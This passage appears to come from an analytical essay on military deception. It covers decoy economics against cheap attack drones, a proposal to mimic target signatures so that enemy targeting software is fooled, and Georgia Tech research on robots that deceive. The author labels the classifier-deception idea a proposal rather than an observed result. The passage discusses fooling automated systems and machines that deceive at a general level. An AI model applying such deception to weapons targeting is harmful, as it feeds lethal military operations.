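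On the ground, costs favour the attacker. A high-end inflatable copy of an armoured vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, while a basic attack drone costs about $400 before its sensor and explosives. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a decoy meant to use up such drones should cost a fraction of $400, but no documentation shows decoys that cheap in use. An expensive decoy may still be worthwhile if it opens a route for real troops. The author therefore judges a deception by whether the enemy spends more than the deceiver and whether the deceiver gains freedom to act. Wagner and Arkin's method of choosing a signal does not account for what either side spends.

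The author's main proposal is to deceive the enemy's automated systems as well as his commanders. Decoys would imitate the signatures that software uses to detect and classify targets, either misleading the software or wasting its capacity. The author calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and adds that not every targeting process is automated. The advantage might also be brief, because once the enemy has confirmed examples of a decoy, he can train his software to recognise it, much as the learning observer in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning* learned to recognise routes that had at first fooled it.

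Georgia Tech's robots offer some indirect support for this proposal. Wagner and Arkin wrote about an enemy soldier, but they deceived a robot that acted automatically on what its camera detected. That robot is more like the author's target than like a human searcher, although a military system that combines several kinds of sensor would be far harder to fool.

The resemblance is weaker on the deceiver's side. A person decided to make the false call at Pokrovsk, and a Russian decoy drone carries the same radar lens no matter who is watching. Fog Defence's decoys use state machines that replicate military signatures, which sounds more like the squirrel robot's fixed rule than the hider's choice among signals. These examples suggest that an army can get a good deal of use out of deceptive machines without letting them decide when and how to deceive, though they don't show whether any army has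 fielded a robot that makes that decision itself.
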